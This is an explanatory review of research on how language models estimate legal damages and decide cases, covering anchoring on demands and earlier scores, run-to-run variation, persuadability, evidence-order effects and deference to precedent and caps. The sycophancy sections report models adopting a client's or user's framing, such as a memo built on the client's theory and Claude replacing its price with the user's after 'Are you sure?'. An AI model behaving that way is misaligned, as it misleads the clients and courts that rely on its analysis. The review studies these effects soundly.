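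The models may have moved their estimates towards the sums claimed, an effect known as anchoring. They may instead have read the answer in the court's reasoning, which often states that a finding of violation is sufficient, meaning that the award is zero. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the models received the claims and the reasoning together.

MiniMax's results suggest that most of the improvement came from reading the answer. Before the change, its errors on zero awards contributed about €7,230 to its mean error of €16,571. Eliminating those errors alone would have reduced the mean to about €9,340, close to the €8,819 it achieved after the change. Its predictions of positive awards therefore probably improved very little on average, even though it was now given what the applicants had asked for.

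That does not show that MiniMax resists anchoring. A claim for €400,000 might have pulled some estimates too high while other claims kept others from going too high, and the effects could have cancelled out. Measuring anchoring requires a controlled experiment that changes only the sum claimed.

### When several sums are defensible

Pu and colleagues caution that several awards may be legally defensible on the same facts, which is also a problem for *LexChain*. If the court awards the woman in the cell €4,000 and a model predicts €9,000, the benchmark records an error of €5,000. That is GPT-5.4's median error with step-by-step prompting, so some of its typical errors may be reasonable disagreements with the court. A prediction of €1.5 million when the award was €7,500 is much harder to defend.

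The researchers suggest that future tests could use ranges instead of single figures. Specialists could set the range for the woman's detention at €3,000 to €10,000, for example. The tests should also include lawyers' predictions, which neither ECtHR-NPD nor *LexChain* has.

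## Run-to-run variation and anchoring on figures

A language model can give different damages figures for the same facts, as two judges can. Suppose a model values a woman's detention in an overcrowded cell at €4,000 before it sees her demand and €5,500 afterwards. The demand may have raised the figure, or the model might have given €5,500 on a second run anyway. Researchers need to know how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same before they can measure the effect of a demand.

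### Identical questions, different answers

*Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025) describes its author's 12,000-test study of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on legal tasks. Each task ran 1,000 times, at settings meant to make the answers as consistent as possible. Answers in different words counted as the same if they meant the same thing. The table shows the range of consistency across the four models.

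| Kind of task | Complex version | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Legal knowledge (multiple choice) | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Legal analysis of new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Legal research | below 26% | 21–75% |

Estimating an award for distress is most like legal analysis, where even the most consistent model was far from stable on complex tasks. Answers counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched, so the outcomes alone probably agreed more often. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the article has no separate results for sums of money.

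For damages, the size of the variation matters. A model that gives slightly different totals each time, as Microsoft's Copilot did in *Matter of Weber*, is less of a problem than one that sometimes finds for the defendant. Even small variation can hide a demand's effect on the award, though. Suppose a model's repeated answers about the woman's award have a standard deviation of €2,000. The difference between two single answers has a standard deviation of about €2,800 through chance alone, so an increase of €1,000 caused by a demand could not be detected by comparing one answer with the demand and one without it. If a researcher averages 50 answers to each version, the standard deviation of the difference falls to €400, and the €1,000 effect can be detected.

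Some models vary less. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* put a pricing question to five models 20 times under each of two conditions, and three gave the same price every time.

### Measuring the pull of a number

Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen number on an estimate, beyond what the number's value as evidence warrants. Researchers often measure it with an anchoring index:

anchoring index = (average answer after the high anchor − average answer after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

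Suppose a model awards the pedestrian with the permanent limp an average of $500,000 when she demands $1 million, and $300,000 when she demands $200,000 on the same facts. The index is (500,000 − 300,000)/(1,000,000 − 200,000) = 0.25, so each extra dollar demanded adds an average of 25 cents to the award. An index of 0 means the answers don't depend on the anchor, and an index of 1 means they move as far as the anchor does.

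*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) recounts the classic anchoring experiment on people. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. People estimated 25% when they saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% when they saw it stop at 65. The estimates differed by 20 points and the wheel numbers by 55, which gives an anchoring index of 0.36, even though everyone could see that the wheel number was irrelevant.

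Some researchers use logarithms instead, which compare the anchors and answers as ratios. The pedestrian's larger demand is five times the smaller one, and the larger award is 1.67 times the smaller, so the logarithmic index is ln(1.67)/ln(5) = 0.32. The same awards gave an index of 0.25 without logarithms, so indices from different studies are not always comparable.

The index also misses any effect that both anchors share, because it compares them with each other and not with a prompt that contains no anchor. If a demand of any size raised the award by $100,000, the index would be zero.

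### Judges and juries

Judicial experience does not prevent anchoring. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) gave hypothetical cases to more than 600 trial judges in three countries. A plaintiff's mention of an award seen on a "court TV show" influenced the damages the judges awarded. Judges also awarded more compensation when they knew about a legal cap on damages. Rachlinski and colleagues argue that people construct a value for an injury when asked, using whatever numbers are at hand, rather than recalling one they already hold.

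Anchors can lower awards too. The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges* describes an experiment in which the defendant asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not be worth the required minimum of $75,000. The request was absurd on the facts, but judges who had read it awarded 29% less than judges who had not.

A meta-analysis of legal anchoring, which pooled the results of many experiments, found an average effect of 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one, according to Palo Alto University's *anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*. If individual awards had a standard deviation of $100,000, an effect of 0.58 would move the average award by $58,000. The effect is probably larger in studies without a control group because they tend to compare a high anchor with a low one, which combines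 the upward and downward pulls. Both figures may be too high, since the meta-analysis found signs that experiments with weak results had gone unpublished.

*Anchoring bias in jury trials*, an article by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, summarises two studies of juries. In a 1996 personal injury experiment, mock jurors awarded more when the plaintiff demanded more. A 2011 study of 31 real civil cases also found that demands influenced awards, but that jurors were more critical of demands for pain and suffering than of demands for economic losses.

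Lawyers disagree about how to use or resist anchoring. An outlandish demand may make the plaintiff less credible, while a defendant who replies with a much lower figure may seem to admit liability. Hearing a number can also make jurors agree with one another, as it did for the students who valued the athlete's concussion, so their agreement is not evidence that the anchor had no effect.

### When a demand is evidence

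A judge or a model can move towards a demand without being biased. If an injured pedestrian asks for $40,000 for future surgery, she may have a quotation from a surgeon, so even someone who hasn't seen it can reasonably treat her figure as a rough guide to the cost. Her figure deserves less weight than an independent valuation because she gains by asking for more. A demand for pain and suffering is weaker evidence still, because it isn't based on a quotation.

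The demand can also set a legal ceiling. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, usually awards no more than the applicant claims. Suppose a model consistently values the pedestrian's limp at $300,000 in a court with such a rule. It should award $200,000 if she demands $200,000, and $300,000 if she demands $1 million. The anchoring index is then 100,000/800,000, or 0.125, although the model has made no mistake. A researcher can avoid this problem by using two demands above the model's valuation, such as $400,000 and $1 million. The award should then be $300,000 each time.

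By the same reasoning, the judges were wrong to raise awards because of a cap when the injury was worth less than the cap. A cap should only reduce awards that would otherwise exceed it.

### Random numbers and reliable sources

Researchers can separate bias from the use of evidence by presenting the same number as coming from different sources. AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Yiderigun Borjigin and colleagues, distinguishes plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and introduces them into the prompt in several ways. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) takes a similar approach with newer models.

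Jhang used 50 questions about quantities with known answers. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. Some prompts described the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and others described it as a figure from a reliable reference source. A sensible reader might move an estimate towards the reference figure but should ignore the random one.

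GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices for the random numbers. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, had a logarithmic index of about 0.95. Its answers after the high random number were, on average, more than twice its answers after the low one, so it was nearly copying the number it was given. The index for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was 0.04, a difference of about 3% between its answers after the high and low numbers.

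This result is encouraging for the best models, but it may not apply to damages. GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer so many of the questions that Jhang dropped the planned formal tests of anchoring for it. A model that can recall the length of a river doesn't need a hint, but it can't recall the correct damages for a limp in the same way.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120b had a median anchoring index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions, but an index between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. The paper points out that the second result may be rational, since the anchor was the only information in the prompt. People, by contrast, move part of the way towards an anchor even when they know something about the answer.

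A claim for pain and suffering falls between these two kinds of question. The model has no correct figure to recall, but it has the medical evidence, and its training data may include awards in similar cases. It is therefore hard to predict from either result how far the model's estimate would move towards the pedestrian's demand.

Other experiments also find large differences between models. In the pricing test with 20 runs per condition, the anchoring index was 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5. The three models whose prices never varied showed no anchoring. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate prices with one another and found that an opening figure influenced them much as it influences people.

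*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) removed run-to-run variation by calculating the probability that a model gave to every whole percentage from 0 to 100, instead of collecting answers. It used questions like Tversky and Kahneman's and compared the probabilities after a low and a high number on a roulette wheel. High numbers reliably shifted the probabilities in Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B, while the results for GPT-2 and two other very small models were mixed. Anchoring can therefore change a model's whole range of likely answers, not just the one it gives. But all six models were small and already old in 2025, so we can't infer from these results how strongly a leading model of 2026 would react.

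The details of an experiment can also affect its conclusion. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) created 2,430 versions of nominally the same experiment by combining nine models with different questions, personas, distances between anchor and answer, ways of mentioning the anchor, and rules for discarding extreme answers. A researcher who tried several versions and reported only the most striking result could make the same model look highly susceptible to anchoring or immune to it.

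### Earlier scores as anchors

A law firm or insurer might show a model an earlier valuation of a claim and ask for a new one. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a similar situation by having eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts contained only the task, the text and the marking rules. Others also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers picked the earlier score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it was unrelated to the text's quality, but they did not tell the models this.

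The experiment came to 192,000 attempts, with 100 repetitions at each of four randomness settings. The table shows how the extra information changed the average score and the share of answers that reached the pass mark of 4.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
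| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

Only Llama 3.1 8B's change in score was small enough to be due to chance. Two of the most capable models in the group had the largest changes, so a stronger model is not necessarily safer. The randomness setting made little difference to the effect, so a user who lowers it to get steadier answers should not expect less anchoring.

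In one case, anchoring made the answers look more consistent. On a creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 assigned a 93% probability to a score beginning with 5 and 7% to one beginning with 4. When the prompt included an earlier score, the probability of a score beginning with 4 rose to almost 100%, and it barely mattered whether the earlier score was 1 or 3.9. An anchoring index could miss most of this effect because it compares only high and low anchors. Someone who checked the answer by asking again could miss it too.

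The experiment changed more than the earlier score. On the same task, just describing the text as a revision lowered GPT-4.1's average from 5.00 to 4.80, while the full set of extra information lowered it to 4.36. A colleague's real valuation, unlike a random score, would also be some evidence of what a claim is worth. Still, the experiment shows that a model's second opinion is not independent if the model has seen the first.

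Kapetanovic and colleagues found a similar effect with categories instead of figures. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that an older program had put in the wrong category under a company's compliance rules. It corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the category the older program had chosen and 11.3% when it did. The same problem may arise when someone asks a model to review a claim that an adjuster has already marked "no liability".

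### The missing experiment on demands

No published experiment appears to give a model the same civil claim several times and change only the sum demanded. Among the closest studies, *Silicon Formalism* (2026) has AI judges decide which state's law applies to a woman's claim against the friend who was driving when she was hurt. It varies the place of the accident, the law and which party is more sympathetic, but keeps her non-economic damages at $750,000. The simulated jurors in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) hear only criminal cases, in which nobody demands damages. The diagnostic run on human-rights awards added the applicants' claims and the court's reasoning at the same time.

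An inexpensive experiment could give a model the pedestrian's case with no demand, with a demand of $400,000 and with a demand of $1 million, running each version 50 times. The prompt would have to say whether the court may award more than she asks for. Further versions could present the same figures as something plainly irrelevant, such as the price of a house in an unrelated lawsuit. If the model's awards rose with the demands but not with the house prices, it would be treating the demand as evidence, though it might still give that evidence too much weight. Awards that also rose with the house prices would indicate anchoring.

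Until someone runs such an experiment, the human results are a reason for caution, but they don't establish how models will behave. An exaggerated demand might influence a model's damages figure less than a juror's, or more.

### Warnings, reasoning and leaving the number out

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether telling GPT-4.1 to ignore an earlier score would stop that score from affecting its mark for one summary. Without this warning, the earlier score and other extra information lowered the model's average mark by 0.43, and each additional point in the earlier score raised the mark by 0.27. The warning reduced the 0.27 to almost nothing, but the presence of an earlier score still lowered the average mark by 0.46 compared with the same warning and no earlier score. An anchoring index would not capture this remaining effect because it measures only how the mark changes with the size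 of the earlier score.

The same warning worked better on the compliance categories. When GPT-4.1 was shown a wrong category for messages that the older program had classified correctly, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong category was shown. Disregarding a label may be easier for a model than working out what mark it would have given without seeing a score, but one test of each kind is not enough to tell.

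Warning a model that a source is unreliable may also lead it to disregard accurate information in that source. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested AI judges that checked whether documents were current, using a record that was sometimes incomplete. The judges missed errors that the record did not show. When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of the errors they had missed, and Claude caught seven of eight. However, the false alarms that the record had prevented also returned. The judges seemed to stop relying on the record instead of weighing it against the documents item by item. By analogy, a model told to disregard the pedestrian's demand for pain and suffering might also disregard her well-documented claim for the cost of surgery.

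The evidence on whether reasoning reduces anchoring is mixed. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) compared 11 models and found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models. Takenami and colleagues also found less in reasoning models. But in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), letting models reason for longer did not reduce anchoring. These results are compatible, because reasoning models may differ from other models in more than how long they reason. With step-by-step instructions, the drop in GPT-4.1's mark on the summary grew from 0.43 to 0.63. Having models restate every number in the prompt before answering helped slightly on all five questions in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

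Asking for several estimates doesn't reliably reduce anchoring either. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the anchoring index for random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B, which had been copying the anchor, but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b, which had been nearly unaffected.

Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave irrelevant information out of the prompt. A demand is harder to leave out because it may cap the damages. A user can ask the model for a valuation from the evidence alone, without showing it the demand, and then apply the cap separately. If the model's valuation is $300,000 and the pedestrian demanded $200,000, the capped figure is $200,000.

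Adding the demand later in the same conversation would defeat the purpose of withholding it. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) reports that when a user had suggested a price, the follow-up question "Are you sure?" often made Claude replace its own recommendation with the user's figure, even an implausible one. ChatGPT revised its recommendations more cautiously.

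## One-sided accounts and persuasive argument

A user can leave a demand out of the prompt, but someone still has to tell the model what happened, and in a damages claim that person usually wants to win. Without lying or mentioning a figure, the owner of the flooded café might write that the burst main destroyed a thriving business, and the contractor's insurer might write that trade in the district was already falling.

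The simplest concern is that a model adopts whichever account it is given. It might accept a client's view of the case because the client is the one asking, or slant its work because the prompt tells it to act for one side. It might also favour whichever lawyer argues better, or give too much weight to the evidence it reads last. Researchers have tested these effects separately, and models are more prone to some than to others.

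### The client's version and the court's findings

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adopt the view or framing of the person it is answering. In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for it in legal consultations. Legal experts took 461 published judgments, 264 Chinese and 197 American, and wrote two versions of each important fact, one that the client believes and one that the court's record supports. On average, the two versions conflicted for 69% of the facts in a case.

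One language model plays the client and answers only from the client's beliefs. The model being tested plays the lawyer, who has up to ten turns to question the client and then writes a memo analysing the case. Up to three other models mark the questions and the memo. In the table, a fact counts as covered if the lawyer model collected it, even if the model misunderstood it. It counts as correctly treated only if the memo also corrects or qualifies the client's version where the court's differs. All scores are out of 1.

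| Model | Facts covered | Facts treated correctly | Legal issues resolved | Necessary questions asked | Memo supported by the consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.583 | 0.541 | 0.576 | 0.934 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.732 | 0.518 | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.730 | 0.531 | 0.348 | 0.355 | 0.873 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 0.738 | 0.506 | 0.365 | 0.372 | 0.870 |
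| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.805 | 0.441 | 0.257 | 0.386 | 0.741 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 0.638 | 0.366 | 0.203 | 0.240 | 0.826 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.202 | 0.102 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.268 |

A model that wrote down everything the client said would cover all the facts but treat correctly only those on which the client and the court agree, just under a third of the total. GPT-5.5 did much better. Grok 4.1 Fast covered almost as many facts as GPT-5.5 but corrected far fewer of them, and more of its memo had no basis in the consultation.

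Zhang and colleagues take a large gap between the first two columns as a sign of sycophancy, but the gap could also arise because a model doesn't know the rule that makes a fact important, or never asks the question that would expose the client's mistake. Even GPT-5.5 earned little more than half the marks for asking the questions the experts considered necessary. The benchmark has no version in which the opposing party is the client, so it can't show whether a model would have made the same mistakes for the other side.

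One of the paper's examples looks more like sycophancy. An employee claimed unpaid performance pay, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a memo that covered 95% of the facts and was fully supported by the consultation. But the memo treated only 10% of the facts correctly and resolved none of the legal issues. The model had analysed the case as one of underpaid wages, which was the client's theory, before establishing whether any contract or company policy promised the performance pay. In the café example, the same mistake would be to calculate the value of the lost regulars without asking when they stopped coming. A reviewer who checked the memo only against the client's statements would find nothing wrong with it.

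In another example, a client gave short, evasive answers about a photograph published online. Kimi K2.6 filled the gaps with assumptions that strengthened the claim. It assumed, for instance, that people could identify the person in the photograph.

The benchmark repeats every case with cooperative, dependent, withdrawn and adversarial clients. Models did worst with dependent clients, who defer to the lawyer, and withdrawn clients, who volunteer little. They did better with adversarial clients, who challenge the lawyer. If models failed mainly because they gave in to pressure, we would expect adversarial clients to cause the most difficulty. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that clients leave out information and models fail to ask for it.

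Legal experts agreed with the panel on 95.5% of the 422 marks they checked. They checked marks for the questions asked and the issues resolved, but not for the treatment of facts, which is the main basis for the evidence of sycophancy.

### Summaries written for one side

A lawyer may openly ask a model to take a side. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal and half from private law. Each model summarised every judgment four times, once with no role, once as a judge and once for each side. Other models then listed the facts in each judgment, labelled them as favourable or unfavourable to one party, and checked which ones appeared in the summaries.

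The summaries written for private parties' lawyers and defence lawyers contained fewer facts than the neutral ones, but the omissions favoured the client only slightly. Slant was measured as the percentage of favourable facts included minus the percentage of unfavourable ones. In private-law cases, summaries for the plaintiff's lawyer scored 1.6 points higher than those for the respondent's lawyer when GPT-4o did the labelling, and 2.5 points higher when a DeepSeek model did. These differences are about as large as the variation between ways of running the measurement. In criminal cases labelled by GPT-4o, summaries with no assigned role slanted more towards the defence (4.7 points) than those written for the defence lawyer (1.2 points).

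The slant was clearer in how the summaries reported the court's reasoning in criminal cases, where the prosecution and defence versions differed by about seven points. Three people with Swiss legal training also read summaries of ten cases. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries. The readers saw much more slant than the count of facts showed, perhaps because of wording and emphasis, though only five of the ten cases were criminal.

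None of this shows that the models misunderstood the judgments. The prompts for the lawyers' summaries asked for arguments for the client and rebuttals of the other side's, which a lawyer might properly want. The prompt for prosecutors asked for both incriminating and exonerating facts, and those summaries were more balanced.

A one-sided summary is dangerous when someone else treats it as neutral. If the café owner's lawyer has a model summarise the file, the summary may omit the 10% fall in sales at the comparable café. An expert's model working from that summary could then reason perfectly and still overstate the loss by $12,000.

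### Stronger and weaker advocates

Judges are supposed to be open to persuasion, since hearings would otherwise be pointless, but they should not simply side with whichever party has the more persuasive lawyer.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured where models fall between these extremes. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed, so either result was defensible. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Twenty model set-ups, some using the same models and others using different ones, then judged the cases after reading the facts and one argument from each side.

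Every advocate argued for each side equally often on average, so each would have won about half the time if arguments made no difference. Instead, the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of cases on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the range across judges was 63% to just over 90%.

The first column of the table gives that last figure for seven of the judges. The second shows how often the verdict changed when the researchers kept the same two arguments but swapped the order of the parties. For the last two columns, a judge first decided the case without any argument and then read one for the opposite result. It saw either that argument alone or the argument as a reply in a conversation that included its first answer.

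| Judge | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Verdict changed when order was swapped | Changed its answer after one opposing argument | Same, with its first answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 87% | 24% | 74% | 46% |
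| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 82% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 71% | 31% | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

The stronger advocate may have found better legal points, so the first column alone doesn't show that the judges were wrong to side with it. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself, and gave one side a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The better-informed side won more often in all eight comparisons, but its share of wins was only 51% to 68%. Legal substance therefore affected who won, though it probably doesn't explain all of a strong advocate's advantage.

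Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Like the models, both rated GPT-5.1 the most persuasive. The models ranked GPT-4o last but neither graduate did, so the models may have been responding to features that lawyers don't value. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, however, so their judgments are not a firm standard either. The number of points made also had some effect, with all four Qwen set-ups tending to favour the advocate who made more and Gemini 3 Pro favouring the one who made fewer.

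The effect of swapping the order of the arguments is easier to interpret, because the order adds no information and a judge should ignore it. Some of the changed verdicts come from ordinary run-to-run variation. GPT-5.1 gave its usual answer 93% of the time when it read no arguments, so two runs on the same case would disagree up to 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 13% of the time, and the 17% of verdicts it changed is not much higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs would disagree at most 6% of the time, and most of its 18% probably comes from adding the arguments and changing their order.

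### Whether larger models resist better

Suttle and Lillis review earlier research in which a single persuader generally tried to change a model's answer. That research found that larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. The results of their own trials, which used two advocates, seem to conflict with that finding. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning looked the least persuadable of all, and Qwen3-8B looked less persuadable than the larger Qwen3-32B.

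The other columns explain most of the conflict. GPT-5 nano changed its answer 82% of the time after reading one opposing argument, and 58% of its verdicts changed when the parties were swapped. Because it could not identify the stronger of two arguments, the better advocate gained little. Large models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro usually kept their answers in both kinds of trial, which is better evidence of independent judgment. The Qwen models fit this pattern less well. The smaller one changed its answer less often than the larger one after a lone argument, but more often when the conversation included its first answer.

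DLawBench offers some evidence that larger models handle one-sided accounts better. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview's score for treating facts correctly was 69% of its score for covering them, compared with 57% for the smaller Qwen3.6-Flash. The figures were 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 64% for its smaller relative, Flash-Lite. These comparisons don't separate resistance to the client's view from general legal ability, so they aren't conclusive.

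Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11% of the time when it read only the opposing argument, and 55% of the time when the same argument came as a reply to its own answer. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also changed its answer much more often in conversation, so model size does not explain the effect. Suttle and Lillis attribute it to sycophancy. The result resembles the pricing experiment in which Claude adopted the user's figure after being asked "Are you sure?" A lawyer who wants to know how Claude Sonnet 4.5 responds to the other side's case should therefore present that case in a new session instead of objecting to the model's first answer.

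### A simulated civil court

The persuadability trials recorded which side won but not the amount awarded. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing damages. It simulates full trials of real Chinese civil cases, with Kimi K2.5 as the judge and Qwen3.5-27B as both the plaintiff and the defendant. Kimi K2.5 also grades each simulated judgment against the real one. A quarter of the grade is for getting the amounts right, and a fifth is for who is liable and in what proportion.

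On a set of 30 cases, the researchers strengthened the instructions for one party at a time:

| Version | Overall score | Accuracy of sums | Accuracy of liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.47 | 4.73 | 6.17 |
| Stronger plaintiff | 5.82 | 4.90 | 6.63 |
| Stronger defendant | 4.91 | 4.27 | 5.50 |

These scores measure how closely the simulated judgment matched the real one, whichever side that favoured, so they don't show that a stronger plaintiff won more money. Chen and colleagues suggest that a clearer plaintiff helps the judge cover the right points by setting out the claims and remedies. They also mention that the plaintiff's demands may have acted as anchors.

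The model may simply have leaned towards whichever side argued better. If the real courts mostly found for the plaintiffs, this would also raise its score with a strong plaintiff and lower it with a strong defendant. The sums awarded in each version would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report them. It gives only average scores from 30 cases, with no measure of how much they would vary if the simulation ran again.

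The same experiments show how a poor summary can affect a later decision. After the main stages of the trial, a model summarises events for use in later stages. Replacing Kimi K2.5 with the smaller Qwen3-32B for this job alone lowered the overall score from 5.47 to 5.07.

### The order of the evidence

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give more weight to what they read last. It used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read both passages and rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. In half of the trials, the model also gave a rating after the first passage. Each model gave 720 final ratings. The human figures for comparison come from an earlier experiment with 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers.

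| Who rated, and how often | Innocent passage last | Guilty passage last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, once | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2, once | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| People, once | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, twice | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, twice | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People, twice | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and people all gave higher ratings when the incriminating passage came last. GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive to order than GPT-4o or people. An extra rating halfway through increased the effect of order in all three groups. It also made GPT-4o's final ratings higher in both orders, which did not happen with people.

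With two ratings, GPT-4o's average moved from below the middle of the scale to above it, though the evidence was the same. A shift like that could decide a civil case. If a claims handler had a model update its estimate after each document in the café's file, the insurer's report might count for more merely because it came last.

Changing the prompt helped little. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced the order effect by about 0.3 points but did not remove it. Asking it to act as a legal expert, or to be ready to justify its answer, made no reliable difference. The models had to answer with only a number, so the results don't show whether writing out their reasoning first would help.

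The order of evidence may affect the damages a model awards as well as its judgments of guilt. When Chen and colleagues changed the order in their simulated civil trials, the score for the accuracy of the sums awarded fell from 4.73 to 4.20, slightly below the score with a stronger defendant. They did not test whether the awards rose or fell.

These experiments changed the order of the evidence, but not the order in which an account narrates events. That order could matter for questions of causation. When two factories pollute a lake, for instance, the answer depends on which reached the threshold first, but a witness may well mention the later discharge before the earlier one.

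### Sympathy, precedent and caps on damages

Some evidence conflicts with this. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A military commander had been convicted of aiding war crimes. In some versions he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while in others he mocked the tribunal. Depending on the version, an earlier decision by the same court supported upholding or reversing the conviction. The commander's later conduct was supposed to be legally irrelevant.

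When the commander was remorseful and precedent supported upholding the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs. About nine in ten law students did the same, but only 40% of the judges did. Across all the versions, precedent significantly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the commander's character did not.

Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. It often mentioned the commander's good conduct but dismissed it. As a side effect of the instruction, its decisions no longer clearly depended on the precedent.

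*Silicon Formalism*, accepted for publication in October 2026, extends this work to newer models and to damages. In the car-accident case, the choice between two states' laws decided whether the injured passenger received her full $750,000 in non-economic damages or only $250,000 under Kansas's cap. In all 200 runs, GPT-5 chose the law that the experiment's designers considered correct, and Gemini 3 Pro matched it. The 61 federal judges chose that law 52% of the time.

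Older and smaller models followed the law less often. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, o4-mini in 79%, Llama 4 Maverick in 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 in 50% each. None of the models favoured the more sympathetic party, and neither did the judges in this experiment.

The cap itself did influence some decisions. The judges applied it 31% of the time, although the law required it 46% of the time. The paper suggests they thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. GPT-4o and both Llama 4 models also applied the cap less often than the law required, but GPT-5 applied it exactly as often as required. A model that failed to apply a valid cap would have overcompensated this passenger by $500,000, even if it had assessed her injuries correctly.

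The comparison with human judges may be too generous to the models. Under one of the two legal tests, judges had to apply the law of the state most closely connected with the case. The designers assumed this meant the state where both people lived. The paper argues that a judge could reasonably have chosen the state where the accident happened, so some of the judges' apparent errors may have been legitimate judgments.

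These findings are compatible with the persuadability trials. In both of Posner and Saran's experiments, the model read arguments from both sides and an agreed or official account of the facts, and the details that might have misled it had little or nothing to do with the legal question. The persuadability trials varied the arguments on that question and used cases without a clear answer. A model might therefore disregard a claimant's sad circumstances but still change its answer substantially in response to a skilful argument about how many customers the café would have kept.

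### The same facts from each side

To test whether a model is responding to the evidence or to how it is presented, a researcher must change the same case in two ways. First, the researcher writes one account for the claimant and one for the defendant, using the same facts in both. The model's answers on causation and damages should not differ. Then the researcher changes a fact that matters, and the answers should change by the right amount in both versions.

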